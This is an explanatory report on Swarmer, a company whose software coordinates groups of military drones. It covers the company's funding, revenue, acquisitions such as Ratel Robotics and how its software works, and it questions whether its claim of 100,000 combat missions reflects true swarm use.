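# Swarmer: Ukrainian AI software for coordinating drone swarms

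## Swarmer's founding, funding and business

Swarmer is a defence technology company whose software lets a small crew direct several military drones at once. Serhii Kupriienko and Alex Fink founded it in May 2023. Ukrainian forces first used the software in combat in April 2024. The company's shares have traded on the Nasdaq stock exchange since March 2026. Swarmer licenses software that runs on other companies' aircraft and has so far built no drones of its own.

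Swarmer markets its software as a way to reduce drones' dependence on individual pilots and radio links. Most small drones at the Ukrainian front need a pilot each, who watches video from the aircraft and steers it by radio. The number of drones in the air therefore depends on the number of trained pilots, and an army can buy ten times as many drones far more easily than it can train ten times as many pilots. The radio link is also vulnerable to jamming, which is interference that cuts a drone off from its operator or from satellite navigation. A jammed drone that cannot continue by itself is usually lost.

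On the company's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, Fink told investors that hardware was no longer the limiting factor in drone warfare (transcript from MarketBeat, 2026). Fink said operators struggle to coordinate large numbers of machines, get reliable decisions from them in real time, and keep them working when communications degrade. This is a seller's description of the market, and it closely matches the product. It also omits that drones dividing a task among themselves need radio to exchange data. Coordinating software can reduce traffic between pilot and aircraft, but it adds traffic between aircraft, which an enemy can also jam.

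Swarmer has in effect conceded this by working with HIMERA, a Ukrainian maker of frequency-hopping radios. The transmitter and receiver in these radios switch frequencies together in a shared pattern, so a jammer has to cover a wide band at once or guess where the signal will be. In Barchart's *Swarmer and HIMERA partner to integrate resilient communications into advanced autonomous systems*, the companies describe the radios as a ready-tested communications layer for missions with several vehicles. This is a press release, which is poor evidence of how well the combination holds up under heavy jamming.

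### A Ukrainian company, in some senses

Before Swarmer, Kupriienko worked at the Ukrainian research arm of Ring, the Amazon-owned maker of doorbell cameras. Swarmer, which Kupriienko and Fink founded, is a Delaware corporation with its head office in Austin, Texas. Its engineers work in Kyiv and Warsaw, and it holds its intellectual property in Estonia. Journalists describe the company's nationality differently. LB.ua's *US Company Swarmer to Acquire Ukrainian Ground Robotics Maker Ratel Robotics* (2026) calls it a US company, while Smith and Lunden (2026), in *Swarmer scoops up UGV maker Ratel Robotics*, call it "Ukrainian-founded".

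Swarmer can fairly be called either Ukrainian or American. Its product grew out of the war in Ukraine and is used by Ukrainian units, but the legal entity that investors own is American, and its management has also shifted toward the US. Kupriienko, a co-founder, stepped down as global chief executive at the end of July 2026, four months after the shares began trading, and no longer has an executive role, but has a board seat until 2029. Nobody has filled the global post, and Fink, the president and US chief executive, is now the most senior executive.

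### The money raised

On 16 September 2025 Swarmer announced a $15 million Series A, a young company's first large sale of shares to professional investors. Broadband Capital Investments led the round, which was described in the announcement as the largest investment in a Ukrainian defence company since Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022.

In its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Swarmer reported receiving only $12.1 million in financing from all sources in 2025, so the Series A cannot have brought in more than that by the end of December. In January 2026 the company sold more shares, which it called Series A-1. Investors had probably agreed to put in $15 million, with some of it arriving later, as start-ups often close a round in stages and announce the total. The $12.1 million figure is the better guide to how much Swarmer had available to spend.

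As a statement about investment in general, the September 2025 claim is out of date, because Swarmer has since beaten that record. In March 2026 it raised $17.25 million, before costs, by selling shares to the public at $5 each, and it has since raised more by other means. A public offering is not a venture round, so this does not settle who holds the record for private investment.

The prospectus filed with the SEC shows that the March offering was an ordinary sale of new shares underwritten by banks. Smith and Lunden instead describe the listing as a merger with a SPAC (a shell company that raises money on the stock market to buy a private business). At $5 a share, $17.25 million corresponds to 3.45 million shares. Modest demand can move a price a long way when so few shares are for sale, which may help explain the rise that followed. Smith and Lunden report that the shares rose by about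 520 per cent on the first day of trading, which would put them near $31. On 9 June they stood at $60.32, about twelve times the offer price.

Swarmer had sold its shares at $5, and the gain as they rose to $60 went to whoever held them. The company benefited from the higher price through an equity line of credit, under which an investor commits to buying new shares in instalments, at prices tied to the market, when the company asks. According to Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Q2 2026 earnings summary*, Swarmer drew $8.8 million in this way between April and June and a further $17.9 million after the quarter ended, for a total of $26.8 million by 10 August. That total is about one and a half times what the public offering raised. Each new share reduces the fraction of the company that existing shareholders own.

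Erik Prince has been Swarmer's non-executive chairman for much of this period. He is best known as the founder of Blackwater, the private security contractor that worked for the US government in Iraq. Others run Swarmer day to day, and Prince's influence shows mainly in what the company has been buying.

### The money earned

Set against these sums, the business itself is tiny. Swarmer had revenue of $329,410 in 2024 and slightly less, $309,920, in 2025.

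| Period | Revenue | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $309,920 | $12.1 million |
| January to March 2026 | $20,325 | $17.25 million from the public offering, before costs, plus the Series A-1 sale |
| April to June 2026 | $216,413 | $8.8 million from the equity line |

The company's revenue totaled about $876,000 from the start of 2024 to the end of June 2026. It raised about $56 million between January 2025 and 10 August 2026, excluding the Series A-1.

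Nearly all of Swarmer's revenue up to March 2026 came from licensing its software to one customer, Smart Machinery Solutions. In its prospectus of 15 June 2026, Swarmer said it did not expect this customer to order again. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was barely $20,000, which suggests that Swarmer had little income from other customers. Second-quarter revenue was 57 per cent higher than in the same quarter of 2025, but with amounts this small, a single contract can cause a swing of that size.

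Costs have grown much faster. Swarmer lost $7.3 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from $1.6 million a year before. Its operating expenses rose from $855,000 to $7.46 million, which *Ukrainian drone software developer Swarmer increased loss to $7.3 million* breaks down into about $5.66 million for administration and sales and $1.81 million for research and development. Some of these expenses come from being a listed company, and some are share-based pay, which uses no cash. Even so, Swarmer spent three times as much on administration and sales as on developing the technology on which its case to investors rests.

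Swarmer had $25.3 million in cash at the end of June, according to Quartr, and raised another $17.9 million through its equity line in the following six weeks. At the second quarter's rate of spending, that money would last more than a year.

Swarmer charges a licence fee of $250 to $6,000 per drone. Its 2025 revenue equals the fees for 52 drones at the top price, or about 1,240 at the bottom price. To cover a quarter's expenses at the level of April to June 2026, it would have to license about 1,240 drones every three months at $6,000 each, or nearly 30,000 at $250. Neither number is absurd in a market where, as Fink said on the earnings call, unmanned systems are proliferating "by the millions". Swarmer also has a good margin on its sales, as software companies tend to: in the second quarter it kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after direct costs. The optimistic case is that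 most of the expensive work, writing the software and testing it in a war, is done, and that further copies cost almost nothing. But the accounts do not yet show a customer buying licences in the numbers Swarmer would need.

Swarmer cites signed agreements potentially worth millions of dollars. Its order book includes both firm commitments, under which the customer must buy, and memorandums of understanding, which record an intention to do business, perhaps with a quantity and a price. Either party can usually walk away from a memorandum without penalty, so only the firm commitments are much of a guide to future revenue. Even these produce revenue only when Swarmer delivers, and under a licence charged per drone, delivery also depends on the manufacturer building and selling its aircraft.

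### From software to vehicles

In June 2026, soon after becoming chairman, Prince set out a plan to address Swarmer's shortage of revenue by acquiring or partnering with companies whose products had already been proven in battle. The argument is that many Ukrainian firms make weapons that work but lack capital and foreign customers, and that a company listed in the United States can supply both. Fink made the same case to The Robot Report, describing Swarmer as a "vehicle" that offers such firms marketing, sales teams on three continents, compliance staff, and a way to raise money.

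Vyriy Industries, which makes small piloted attack drones, has also bought or invested in five Ukrainian defence companies, and MITS Capital is assembling several manufacturers under a Danish-Ukrainian group. Swarmer's share price gives it an advantage over them because it can pay for acquisitions largely in its own stock.

In August 2026, Swarmer (2026) announced the formation of Vectus Air Defense Systems with Prince, who founded the new company. Swarmer is taking a 20 per cent stake. Prince is therefore on both sides of the deal, as chairman of Swarmer and founder of Vectus. Such deals are lawful and not rare, but outside shareholders have reason to look closely at the price. Swarmer's partnership with the drone company Powerus is aimed at the American market, specifically the Pentagon's drone competition. Success there would matter to Swarmer because its software's combat use has been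 in Ukraine and almost all its revenue has come from a single customer.

On 10 September 2026, Swarmer made by far its largest move, agreeing to buy Ratel Robotics, a Ukrainian maker of unmanned ground vehicles. These are remote-controlled machines on wheels or tracks that carry ammunition, evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines, and in some versions attack. Ratel's founder, Taras Ostapchuk, who served in the Ukrainian armed forces, would stay on as chief executive and report to Fink. Ratel has more than 300 employees and Swarmer about 200, so most of the combined staff would work for a manufacturer. LB.ua cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s view that the purchase could be among the largest yet in Ukraine's unmanned-systems industry.

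When it announced the deal, Swarmer (2026) said Ratel had won $86 million in contracts so far that year, nearly 280 times Swarmer's own revenue for the whole of 2025. It added that Ratel's products made up about 37 per cent of the $247 million that Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency spent on ground vehicles between 1 January and 18 April. That share would be about $91 million in under four months, which is more than the total contracts Swarmer reported for the year to September. Exchange rates or sales through intermediaries might explain the difference. Either way, Ratel is a far bigger business than Swarmer, although the $86 million is the value of its contracts, not its revenue or profit.

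According to secwatch.observer's *Swarmer to acquire Ratel Robotics for up to $224M* (2026), a machine-written summary of the SEC filing, the sellers would receive $7.2 million in cash and 1,064,942 Swarmer shares when the deal closes. They could earn up to another $7.2 million in cash and 4,422,125 shares if Ratel meets targets for 2026 to 2028. The maximum price of $224 million implies a value of about $38 per share. At that price, the sellers would get about $48 million at closing, and the remaining $176 million would depend on Ratel's results.

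Because shares make up about 94 per cent of the maximum, the headline figure depends on Swarmer's share price. At June's price of $60.32 the package would be worth around $345 million, and at the original $5 about $42 million. The sellers' return therefore depends at least as much on Swarmer's shares as on their own vehicles. Swarmer can use its highly valued shares to gain a factory and a stream of orders while spending little cash, which makes sense if it suspects the share price may fall.

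The purchase was still pending in November. Swarmer expected to complete it in the fourth quarter of 2026, but first needed its shareholders to approve issuing new stock and the Ukrainian competition authority to clear the deal. In its third-quarter results that month, Swarmer (2026) still described itself in terms of its autonomy software. In a separate November statement on the acquisition, Swarmer (2026) said it intended to start selling complete systems directly.

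The Ratel deal would make Swarmer a different business from the one investors bought into in March. In the press release announcing the deal, Swarmer described itself as "not a drone manufacturer" and as independent of any single platform. This neutrality has been part of its appeal to drone makers, who can use its software without helping a rival. Ratel, however, is developing two aerial drones. Once Swarmer owns Ratel, a manufacturer that licenses the software will be paying a competitor, and may have to share technical details of its aircraft with it to make the software work.

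## What the software does, and whether it makes a swarm

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide a task among themselves after launch, without a pilot for each. Many people use the word more loosely for any large drone raid, and the usual example is Russia's attacks with hundreds of Shahed drones. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) points out that these drones generally follow routes assigned before take-off, which makes the raid a large salvo rather than a swarm. If air defences shoot down ten, the rest fly on to their own targets and none is redirected to the targets of the ten. Planners can time the routes so that drones arrive from several sides in the same minute, which may look like teamwork from the ground even though the timing was set before launch.

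Giving one pilot many drones does not make a swarm either. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system, already in use at the front, in which the operator marks an area on a map and software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones fly there without GPS. The operator then switches between them with a click and flies each one by hand for the last few minutes. This spares pilots a lot of work, but in the ministry's account the drones never pass jobs to each other. Brave1, a government-backed body that promotes Ukrainian defence technology, also treats sharing an operator and communicating between drones as separate abilities. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's $1,200 drone is getting an upgrade*, it expects interceptor drones to do the first sooner than the second.

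Kupriienko made the same distinction in a podcast interview while he was still Swarmer's chief executive (The Vertical Space, *#95 Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer*). He said that drones in a swarm must work out among themselves how to reach a goal that people set. He did not count automation, or an operator switching between drones, as swarming. The drones need not fly close together, but generals and large arms firms asked him about formations so often that he eventually told his engineers to add some. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports a stricter definition from him, in which every drone has complete information about all the others and can make decisions independently, with no leader and no single point of failure.

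### Three layers

Swarmer's product has three parts. Swarmer OS runs on each drone, Swarmer AI coordinates the group, and Swarmer UI is the operator's control screen. Until early 2026 the company called them Trident, Minas and Styx, and press accounts often use "Styx" for the whole product.

The operator uses the control screen to choose the drones, draw the search area and authorise the use of force. The operator also marks places to avoid, such as the area around a friendly air-defence battery that fires at anything in the air. Swarmer AI turns these instructions into tasks for individual drones. Swarmer OS delivers and secures the data that passes between drones and crew, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The drones send back video and information about their condition, which Swarmer AI uses to revise the plan. Kupriienko told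 Mind.ua in *Lords of the Swarm*, an early profile of the company, that this constant replanning distinguishes a swarm from a mere group of drones.

If the group has no leader, at least some of the coordinating software has to run on the aircraft. Many small drones lack a suitable computer. The head of Powerus, Swarmer's American partner, says in InternetUA's *Українська технологія для запуску роїв дронів зацікавила Пентагон* (2026) that the system usually includes a smartphone-sized device that manufacturers can fit to existing drone models.

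Swarmer says in its June 2026 prospectus that it uses AI only for narrow tasks, such as classifying objects, choosing paths and assigning targets, within software that otherwise follows fixed rules. Engineers can check in advance how a rule-based program will respond to a given input, whereas a machine-learning model learns from examples and can fail on a scene unlike any in its training data. The fixed rules limit the harm the model can do. A rule could, for example, reject a path the model proposes if it crosses a forbidden area. Kupriienko described the same design to Mind.ua years earlier, saying that an algorithmic framework fixes what the model can and cannot do, so that the system stays predictable for its user.

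This is a sensible way to build such a system, but the rules depend on the model's output. If the classifier labels a farm lorry as a military one, the rest of the software, working as designed, will treat it as military. Kupriienko told The Vertical Space that the field had trained its computer vision on pictures of cats from the internet, and that nothing trained that way worked on the battlefield.

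Navigation is another weak part, and Swarmer buys it from other companies. Kupriienko said his team had checked more than 16 suppliers, and that products sold as proven often worked only about half the time on the test range. The engineers who wrote the targeting stage therefore assumed that the drones might arrive 300 metres from the intended point, and gave them ways to handle it. A pilot can take over one malfunctioning drone but not 25 at once, so a swarm's software needs a prepared response to each likely failure. The first combat version handled only one type of drone and had a "big red button" that brought the drone home.

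### A mission with three drones

The most detailed public account of a mission is a September 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report, which To Vima republished. It is based on interviews with Kupriienko and a Ukrainian officer whose unit uses the software. The target is typically a Russian trench, and the group consists of one reconnaissance drone and two drones carrying small bombs.

The operator gives the drones a zone to search for an enemy position and an order to engage. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers to follow. Once they are on their way, the software on the drones determines which bomber will release its bombs over the target and when. If one drone runs out of battery, the others adapt.

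*Drone Swarms Go to War* adds that the choice of bomber depends on distance from the target, remaining battery power and available munitions, and that the bombers keep attacking until they register the target as destroyed. It says the operator orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video. The *Journal*'s wording doesn't make clear whether the order comes before or after anyone has seen the target, which matters for who decides to strike. The paper's account is second-hand and credits the officer with a remark that the *Journal* quotes from Kupriienko, so its extra details deserve some caution.

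The more recent *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) describes software that helps determine which drone is best placed to continue, based on location, payload and chances of survival. It is unclear how the software would estimate those chances. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, drones running the 2025 software could not take evasive action when fired at.

The trench mission fits the ordinary definition of a swarm, since the drones exchange information and divide the bombing between them after launch. It is doubtful that the mission meets Kupriienko's stricter definition. The group has only one reconnaissance drone, and if the enemy shoots it down, the bombers may have nothing to guide them. The reconnaissance drone looks very much like a single point of failure, unless a bomber can take over the scouting.

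In Malay Mail's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, Fink describes two ways crews use the software. In one, operators select targets and the drones carry out the strikes autonomously. In the other, the system brings several drones to an area and human pilots then take over for the attack. The second mode closely resembles the defence ministry's multi-drone control, which Kupriienko's definition of a swarm excludes, so a flight that uses Swarmer's software is not necessarily a swarm flight.

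### The people it saves

Three people run the trench mission: a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. The officer said it would take nine without the software, and Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* gives the same numbers. The software therefore cuts the crew from three people per drone to one. This is still some way from one soldier commanding a fleet, but it frees six people on every mission and would free more if the same three could handle eight drones.

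These numbers leave out most of the work on the ground. Bob Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, notes in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that each Ukrainian drone operator depends on drivers, engineers, and specialists in communications and bomb assembly. Coordinating software does not reduce the work of loading bombs, which increases with the number of drones.

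The software probably saves more on personnel than on training. Kupriienko estimates that a talented recruit can learn to fly a small attack drone in two to four weeks, and that learning to maintain a large reconnaissance model takes up to four weeks more. Some pilots whose work the software would take over told him they feared that an army with self-flying drones would send them to the trenches.

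### How large a group

The officer typically used three drones and knew of units that had used as many as eight. The company gives much higher figures for what the software can manage.

| Drones in a group | What the number describes |
|---|---|
| 3 | Usual combat group in 2025, according to the officer |
| 8 | Largest combat group the officer reported |
| 10 to 15 | What the company said its first version could already combine |
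| 25 | Largest test that Swarmer had reported by September 2025 |
| More than 100 | A test Swarmer was then preparing |
| 690 | Limit built into the software, according to Kupriienko |
| Hundreds | What the 2025 software can control, according to the prospectus |
| Thousands | Swarmer's target for 2026, according to the prospectus |

The "hundreds" in the prospectus fit the software's design limit. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025) gives that limit as 690 units connected at once, and Kupriienko said his team could raise it when somebody reached it. Such a limit is a poor guide to how many drones a crew can use under fire, and Swarmer's claims have exceeded actual use before. The first version was supposed to handle 10 to 15 drones, but well over a year later the largest combat group the officer knew of was still smaller than that. In spring 2026 Kupriienko told Kryzhanivska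 that Swarmer had spent the past six or seven months trying to get groups of ten or more small attack drones into operational use. These are different aircraft from the bombers, so the work was partly new, but groups of ten were evidently still a goal.

Communication makes large groups hard to coordinate. A group of *n* drones contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so pairs multiply much faster than drones. Three drones make 3 pairs, eight make 28, 25 make 300 and 100 make 4,950, and the design limit of 690 would make 237,705. If every drone must have full information about all the others, data from each one has to reach every other. Several drones can hear the same broadcast, so each pair does not need a separate transmission, but all the drones share a limited amount of radio capacity. In a mesh network, where drones pass data directly to one another, a message for a distant drone may also have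 to be relayed by those in between, and each relay uses some of that capacity.

Swarmer has already met this problem with far fewer than 690 drones. The officer told the *Journal* that at one stage the drones were swapping too much information and overloading the network. The report presents this as an early, passing problem and does not explain the fix. Engineers usually deal with such overloads by sending updates less often, or only when something has changed. But each drone then works from a slightly older picture of the group, so two bombers may both go for the same target.

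Russia's V2U attack drones avoid some of the radio traffic by watching one another. According to *Stronger together* (2026), each has wings of a different colour to mark its place in the queue for targets, and a drone that sees the one ahead miss takes over its target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may go before its turn and cause those behind it to do the same.

Zak Kallenborn, an expert on drone warfare at King's College London, told the *Journal* that all drone swarms were likely to have trouble maintaining stable and reliable links. Kupriienko considers the network a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. *Stronger together* reports that some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because mesh networks are hard to scale.

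Flying many drones together is a comparatively old capability. The US military flew more than 100 small Perdix drones as a group in 2016, in an unopposed demonstration. Groups of armed drones have stayed much smaller. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* describes a January 2026 trial in Florida in which the American firm Auterion had one operator direct three drones at three targets. The Ukrainian officer's usual mission also uses three drones.

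There has been little sign since then of larger groups in combat. In May 2026 Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told AFP that drone swarms were "in the testing phase". Andrii Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief of the armed forces, said that such projects were growing but not large-scale. In August, Militarnyi's commentary still referred to three, eight or 25 drones, and described the combat deployments as tactical. The only hint of larger groups comes from Russian military commentators, who described strikes by 300 to 400 Ukrainian drones on a narrow front in March 2026. *Stronger together* suggests that swarms may have played a role, but the commentators' description would fit an ordinary salvo just as well, and the report doesn't link the strikes to Swarmer.

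### Does it count?

Tollast told the *Journal* in 2025 that the Ukrainian operations were not what many would consider a full swarm, which could mean hundreds of drones moving together intelligently and reacting autonomously. In July 2026, Tollast wrote for RUSI that swarms had not yet been used on any meaningful scale in Ukraine, and proposed a plainer name for current technology, "Single Operator, Multi-Platform". Kallenborn was more impressed by the Ukrainian missions and said that swarms had until then been "more prophecy than reality".

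The two apply different standards. A definition based on behaviour has no minimum size, and three drones that reassign a bombing run among themselves can meet it. Militarnyi's commentary likewise describes "elements of real swarm behavior" in Swarmer's system. But much of the military excitement about swarms concerns their power to overwhelm air defences, which requires large numbers of drones. Nobody has shown Swarmer's software doing this in combat.

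Small groups can still be useful. Tollast said that "even a small level of autonomous teaming would be impressive", and later argued that waiting for fully autonomous swarms would mean missing gains available sooner. One operator could launch a salvo of drones that reroute or turn back by themselves when they encounter jamming, which Tollast considers technically easy. Planning software also makes a large attack quicker to prepare.

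Kupriienko's argument for small groups comes from a conversation with several drone pilots when the company was starting. He asked them to imagine attacking a building together, with the ability to pause whenever they needed to talk. They soon found options they never had time to discuss in flight, such as one pilot bringing a penetrating charge and another following with a second explosive. He estimated that people would take ten minutes to agree on this and computers about 15 milliseconds. The numbers are rough, but a difference that large is a reason even two or three drones might gain from coordinating by machine. In the records Swarmer studied, pilots who tried to work together did so in groups of no more than three.

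The *Journal* notes that swarm technology makes each drone more expensive, a drawback for an army that loses huge numbers of them. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells rival autonomy software, calls swarms "totally overhyped" and compares the fixation on them to one with the italics button in Microsoft Word. Azhnyuk thinks it is more valuable to have drones that can navigate, select targets and attack by themselves, whether or not they fly in groups.

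Azhnyuk has a product to sell, but some evidence supports the idea that group behaviour is not the only source of value. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first units to use the ministry's multi-drone control regularly, doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. The battalion used automatic routes and navigation without GPS, and an operator clicked from one drone to the next. The ministry does not give the number of deliveries before or after, so the gain could be anything from a few extra flights to a substantial change in how the battalion supplies its positions.

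## What the claim of 100,000 combat missions counts

Swarmer's main evidence that its software works in war is its claim that Ukrainian forces have flown more than 100,000 combat missions with it since April 2024. According to the June 2026 prospectus, the count covers flights by drones equipped with Swarmer OS at "varying degrees of autonomy". The total could therefore include flights by a single drone steered by a pilot, as well as group flights on which pilots take over for the attack.

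Counting flights also gives a higher total than counting attacks, because the usual three-drone assault on a trench is one operation for the crew but three flights.

The company's wording varies. In a February 2026 press release, Swarmer said its technology had "completed" the missions, which suggests that the software flew them. Fink and Westlake write that the technology "supported" them, which fits the definition better.

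### How the figure grew

In the press release announcing Swarmer's Series A on 16 September 2025, Kupriienko spoke of "tens of thousands of missions", while the product description mentioned data from over 82,000. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian startup Swarmer raises $15 million in round A* (2025) repeated both figures the same day. That month Defense One reported a third figure from Kupriienko, more than 70,000 operations, which may come from an earlier conversation.

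By February 2026 Swarmer was saying "more than 100,000" combat missions, and the wording stayed the same for months. Lantronix (2026), an American hardware company designing an onboard computer for Swarmer's software, used it in a joint announcement in July. Fink and Westlake used it on 30 September.

The 82,000 missions from April 2024 to mid-September 2025 average about 4,800 a month. At that pace the total would have passed 100,000 in early January 2026 and reached about 140,000 by the end of September. The unchanged claim of "more than 100,000" could mean that use has slowed, because a business that wants to show growth normally updates such a figure. But the claim would still be true at 140,000, and a company may prefer to repeat a round number that its lawyers have already approved. The weak sales of early 2026 would fit a slowdown, but they are poor evidence of one because a drone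 licensed earlier can keep flying without bringing in new revenue.

The total is not absurdly high for this war. Swarmer said in a September 2025 release that Ukraine was due to send close to five million drones into combat that year. A rate of 4,800 missions a month is about 58,000 a year, which would be little more than 1 per cent of all flights even if each of those drones flew only once.

### When the missions began

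Swarmer has given both 2023 and April 2024 as the start of combat use. The company was founded only in May 2023, so the earlier date may refer to a trial. Swarmer now uses April 2024 when it gives the mission count.

The *Wall Street Journal* report in To Vima says Ukrainian forces first used the technology "around a year ago", which would put the start later, in about autumn 2024. It says they used it first to lay mines and later against Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure.

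The dates may differ because units began flying single drones with the software in April 2024 and began coordinating groups several months later. The *Journal* was writing about swarm attacks, so its sources may have dated only the group function. If so, the first months of Swarmer's count include no swarm missions. Alternatively, "around a year" may have been a loose estimate, or the paper's sources may not have known of earlier use by other units.

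### The one user on record

The only user who has given a public count is the Ukrainian officer the *Journal* interviewed. By September 2025 the officer's unit had used Swarmer's technology "more than a hundred times", usually with three drones.

According to Lantronix's announcement, Swarmer's software has flown missions with nearly 50 Ukrainian units since April 2024. If all of them were using it by September 2025, the 82,000 missions claimed at the time would average more than 1,600 per unit, and if fewer were using it, the average would be higher. A hundred attacks with three drones each come to 300 flights, less than a fifth of 1,600.

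The officer's figure is a minimum, and some units surely fly far more than others. The officer may also have counted only coordinated attacks, leaving out flights in which the unit used the software for something simpler. This would explain the gap most easily, and would mean coordinated attacks make up a small part of the company's total.

Kupriienko's comments suggest that large coordinated groups were rare. According to DroneXL's *Ukrainian Drone Swarm Startup Swarmer Raises $17.9M In Record Defense Tech Funding* (2025), Kupriienko said one operator could potentially control 20 or more drones but that the numbers in practice were lower. "We're only beginning to fully integrate systems with partners at scale", Kupriienko said, adding that every drone needs people to carry, prepare and check it. The same article says that 82,000 combat missions had "validated" the technology. Those missions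 may well have validated parts of it, such as the software's ability to run on a drone in a war zone, but they are much weaker evidence for one operator controlling 20 drones, which by Kupriienko's account crews were not yet doing. In May 2026 a defence ministry official said that swarms were still being tested, which is hard to reconcile with 100,000 swarm missions but consistent with 100,000 flights of all kinds.

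Swarmer concedes something similar in its prospectus, telling investors it has had "limited opportunities" to assess its technology in the field at full scale. Companies write such warnings broadly because shareholders can sue over omitted risks, but this one is easy to believe because the software is supposed to manage hundreds of drones and the largest combat group on record has eight. Even 100,000 flights by one to three drones would leave the behaviour of a group of 200 almost untested.

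### Whether the revenue fits

Swarmer's accounts provide another rough check on the figure. Its revenue from the start of 2024 to the end of March 2026 was $659,655, or about $6.60 for each of 100,000 missions. Swarmer charges per drone rather than per flight, so whether such a small amount is plausible depends on how often each drone flies.

At the lowest listed price of $250 per drone, the revenue would pay for about 2,600 licences. Those drones would have to average about 38 missions each to reach 100,000. If every drone flew until it crashed or the enemy shot it down, about one flight in 38 would end in a loss. Bombers that drop their load and return could fly that many missions. The bombers in Swarmer's usual three-drone group work this way and may carry up to 25 small bombs each, according to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, a summary from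 DeepLearning.AI.

Single-use attack drones could not account for the 100,000 missions, because each one destroys itself on its first successful mission. That many missions would need 100,000 licences, which would cost $25 million even at $250 each, about 38 times what Swarmer earned. The top price of $6,000 does not fit the claim either, because the revenue would then cover only 110 drones, and each would have to survive about 900 flights, more than one a day for nearly two years.

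The calculation shows only that the accounts do not rule out 100,000 missions, as long as reusable drones flew most of them. It cannot establish how many drones carry the software, because the prices date from 2026, the main customer paid lump sums, and Swarmer may have let some units use the software without charge.

### The missing results

Even an exact count of flights would not show how well they went. Swarmer has not published how often its drones hit their targets, how many it loses, or how often the software makes errors such as misidentifying an object or sending two bombers to the same place. It also has not compared its results with those of piloted drones.

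The comparison with pilots' success rate matters most to a buyer. The software cuts the crew to a third, so if its missions succeeded only a third as often as piloted ones, it would save no personnel per successful mission. The army would also use three times as many drones for each success, and Ukraine is already short of people and of money for drones. If the success rate were close to that of pilots, the software would be a large gain. No public evidence shows which case is closer to the truth.

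A fair comparison would also have to use similar missions. Commanders may give the software easy targets, such as a fixed trench, and leave moving vehicles to their best pilots. The software's hit rate would then overstate its ability. The rate could instead understate its ability if units saved the software for places where jamming made piloting impossible, since a poor result there might still be better than any pilot could achieve.

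Swarmer has a good reason for some of this secrecy, since Russia could use detailed loss figures to learn which of its jammers work. Secrecy may also explain why analysts told the *Journal* that, until they heard of the Ukrainian operations, they had not known of any military using swarms regularly in combat. By then Swarmer was claiming 82,000 missions.

No independent assessment of the software's combat performance appears to be public. The closest is a trial with OGT, an American partner that put the software on its Chimera systems. Security World Market's *Technological partnership advances drone swarm capabilities in US* says the systems stayed overseas for operators to test and evaluate, and returned to the United States in early 2026 with "valuable operational feedback". It gives no results, and OGT has a commercial interest in good ones. Ukraine's defence ministry or an allied government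 could test the software and publish a summary without revealing tactics. For instance, it could compare the software with experienced pilots on a range, using the same targets and the same jamming.

### Combat data as an asset

The missions are supposed to matter to investors as a source of data as well as proof. Each flight leaves a record of where the drone went, what its sensors picked up and what happened. Swarmer says it uses these records to make the software more resilient and to train its models to imitate skilled pilots. Better software should attract more units, whose flights then produce more data. Fink calls this a compounding advantage that competitors working in laboratories cannot replicate.

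This has some merit, because a test range cannot reproduce every form of Russian jamming, or the smoke, mud and camouflage that make camera images hard to interpret at the front.

How useful the data is depends on what the drones recorded. Swarmer describes the collection only as "terabytes". If it held ten terabytes, each of the 100,000 missions would average 100 megabytes, enough for a detailed flight log and some pictures, or a few minutes of compressed video. The data's usefulness also depends on how many missions involved several drones working together. Software can learn to navigate and recognise targets from records of single drones, but it can't learn from them how drones divide work, which is the ability Swarmer most wants to sell. If most of the 100,000 flights were solo, the company has far less data on swarming than it would if all of them had been swarm missions.

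Rivals can also get combat data in other ways. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that Enabled Intelligence will train drone AI on 500,000 hours of video from the war. If Swarmer's missions lasted half an hour on average, 100,000 of them would total 50,000 hours, a tenth as much. Video alone does not show the operator's orders or the messages between drones, so Swarmer's records could still be more useful for coordination, though the larger collection may be better for recognising a tank under a net.

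The Ukrainian state has also given British companies access to its battlefield data for developing AI drones, through a programme called Avengers AI Labs (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). A British competitor can now train its AI on data from the front without having flown missions there.

Swarmer also relies on other people's data. In a September 2025 release, it said its system had learned from its own 82,000 missions and from "millions more flown by others". It has since partnered with Molfar Intelligence, which gathers and cross-checks satellite observations, geolocated images and battlefield reports. Fink and Westlake say Swarmer can use these datasets to improve object recognition. Using outside data is sensible, but it weakens the claim that Swarmer's own flights give it something nobody else can obtain.

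In July 2026, Swarmer made a deal with the American company Brightline Interactive, which makes the software platform SpatialCore. RBC-Ukraine's *Досвід українських дронів піде на навчання ШІ для США* (2026) reports that the two companies will combine SpatialCore with Swarmer's coordination software and pool data from many types of drone to speed up AI training for the Pentagon. The pool will include data from drones whose manufacturers have never worked with Swarmer. Fink said the combination would give access to data from millions of missions, many times the number Swarmer counts as its own.

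Swarmer's combat record probably makes it an attractive partner in such a deal, while Brightline brings Pentagon connections and existing contract arrangements. So the missions can have commercial value even if their data is not unique. For now, the agreement is only a memorandum of understanding.

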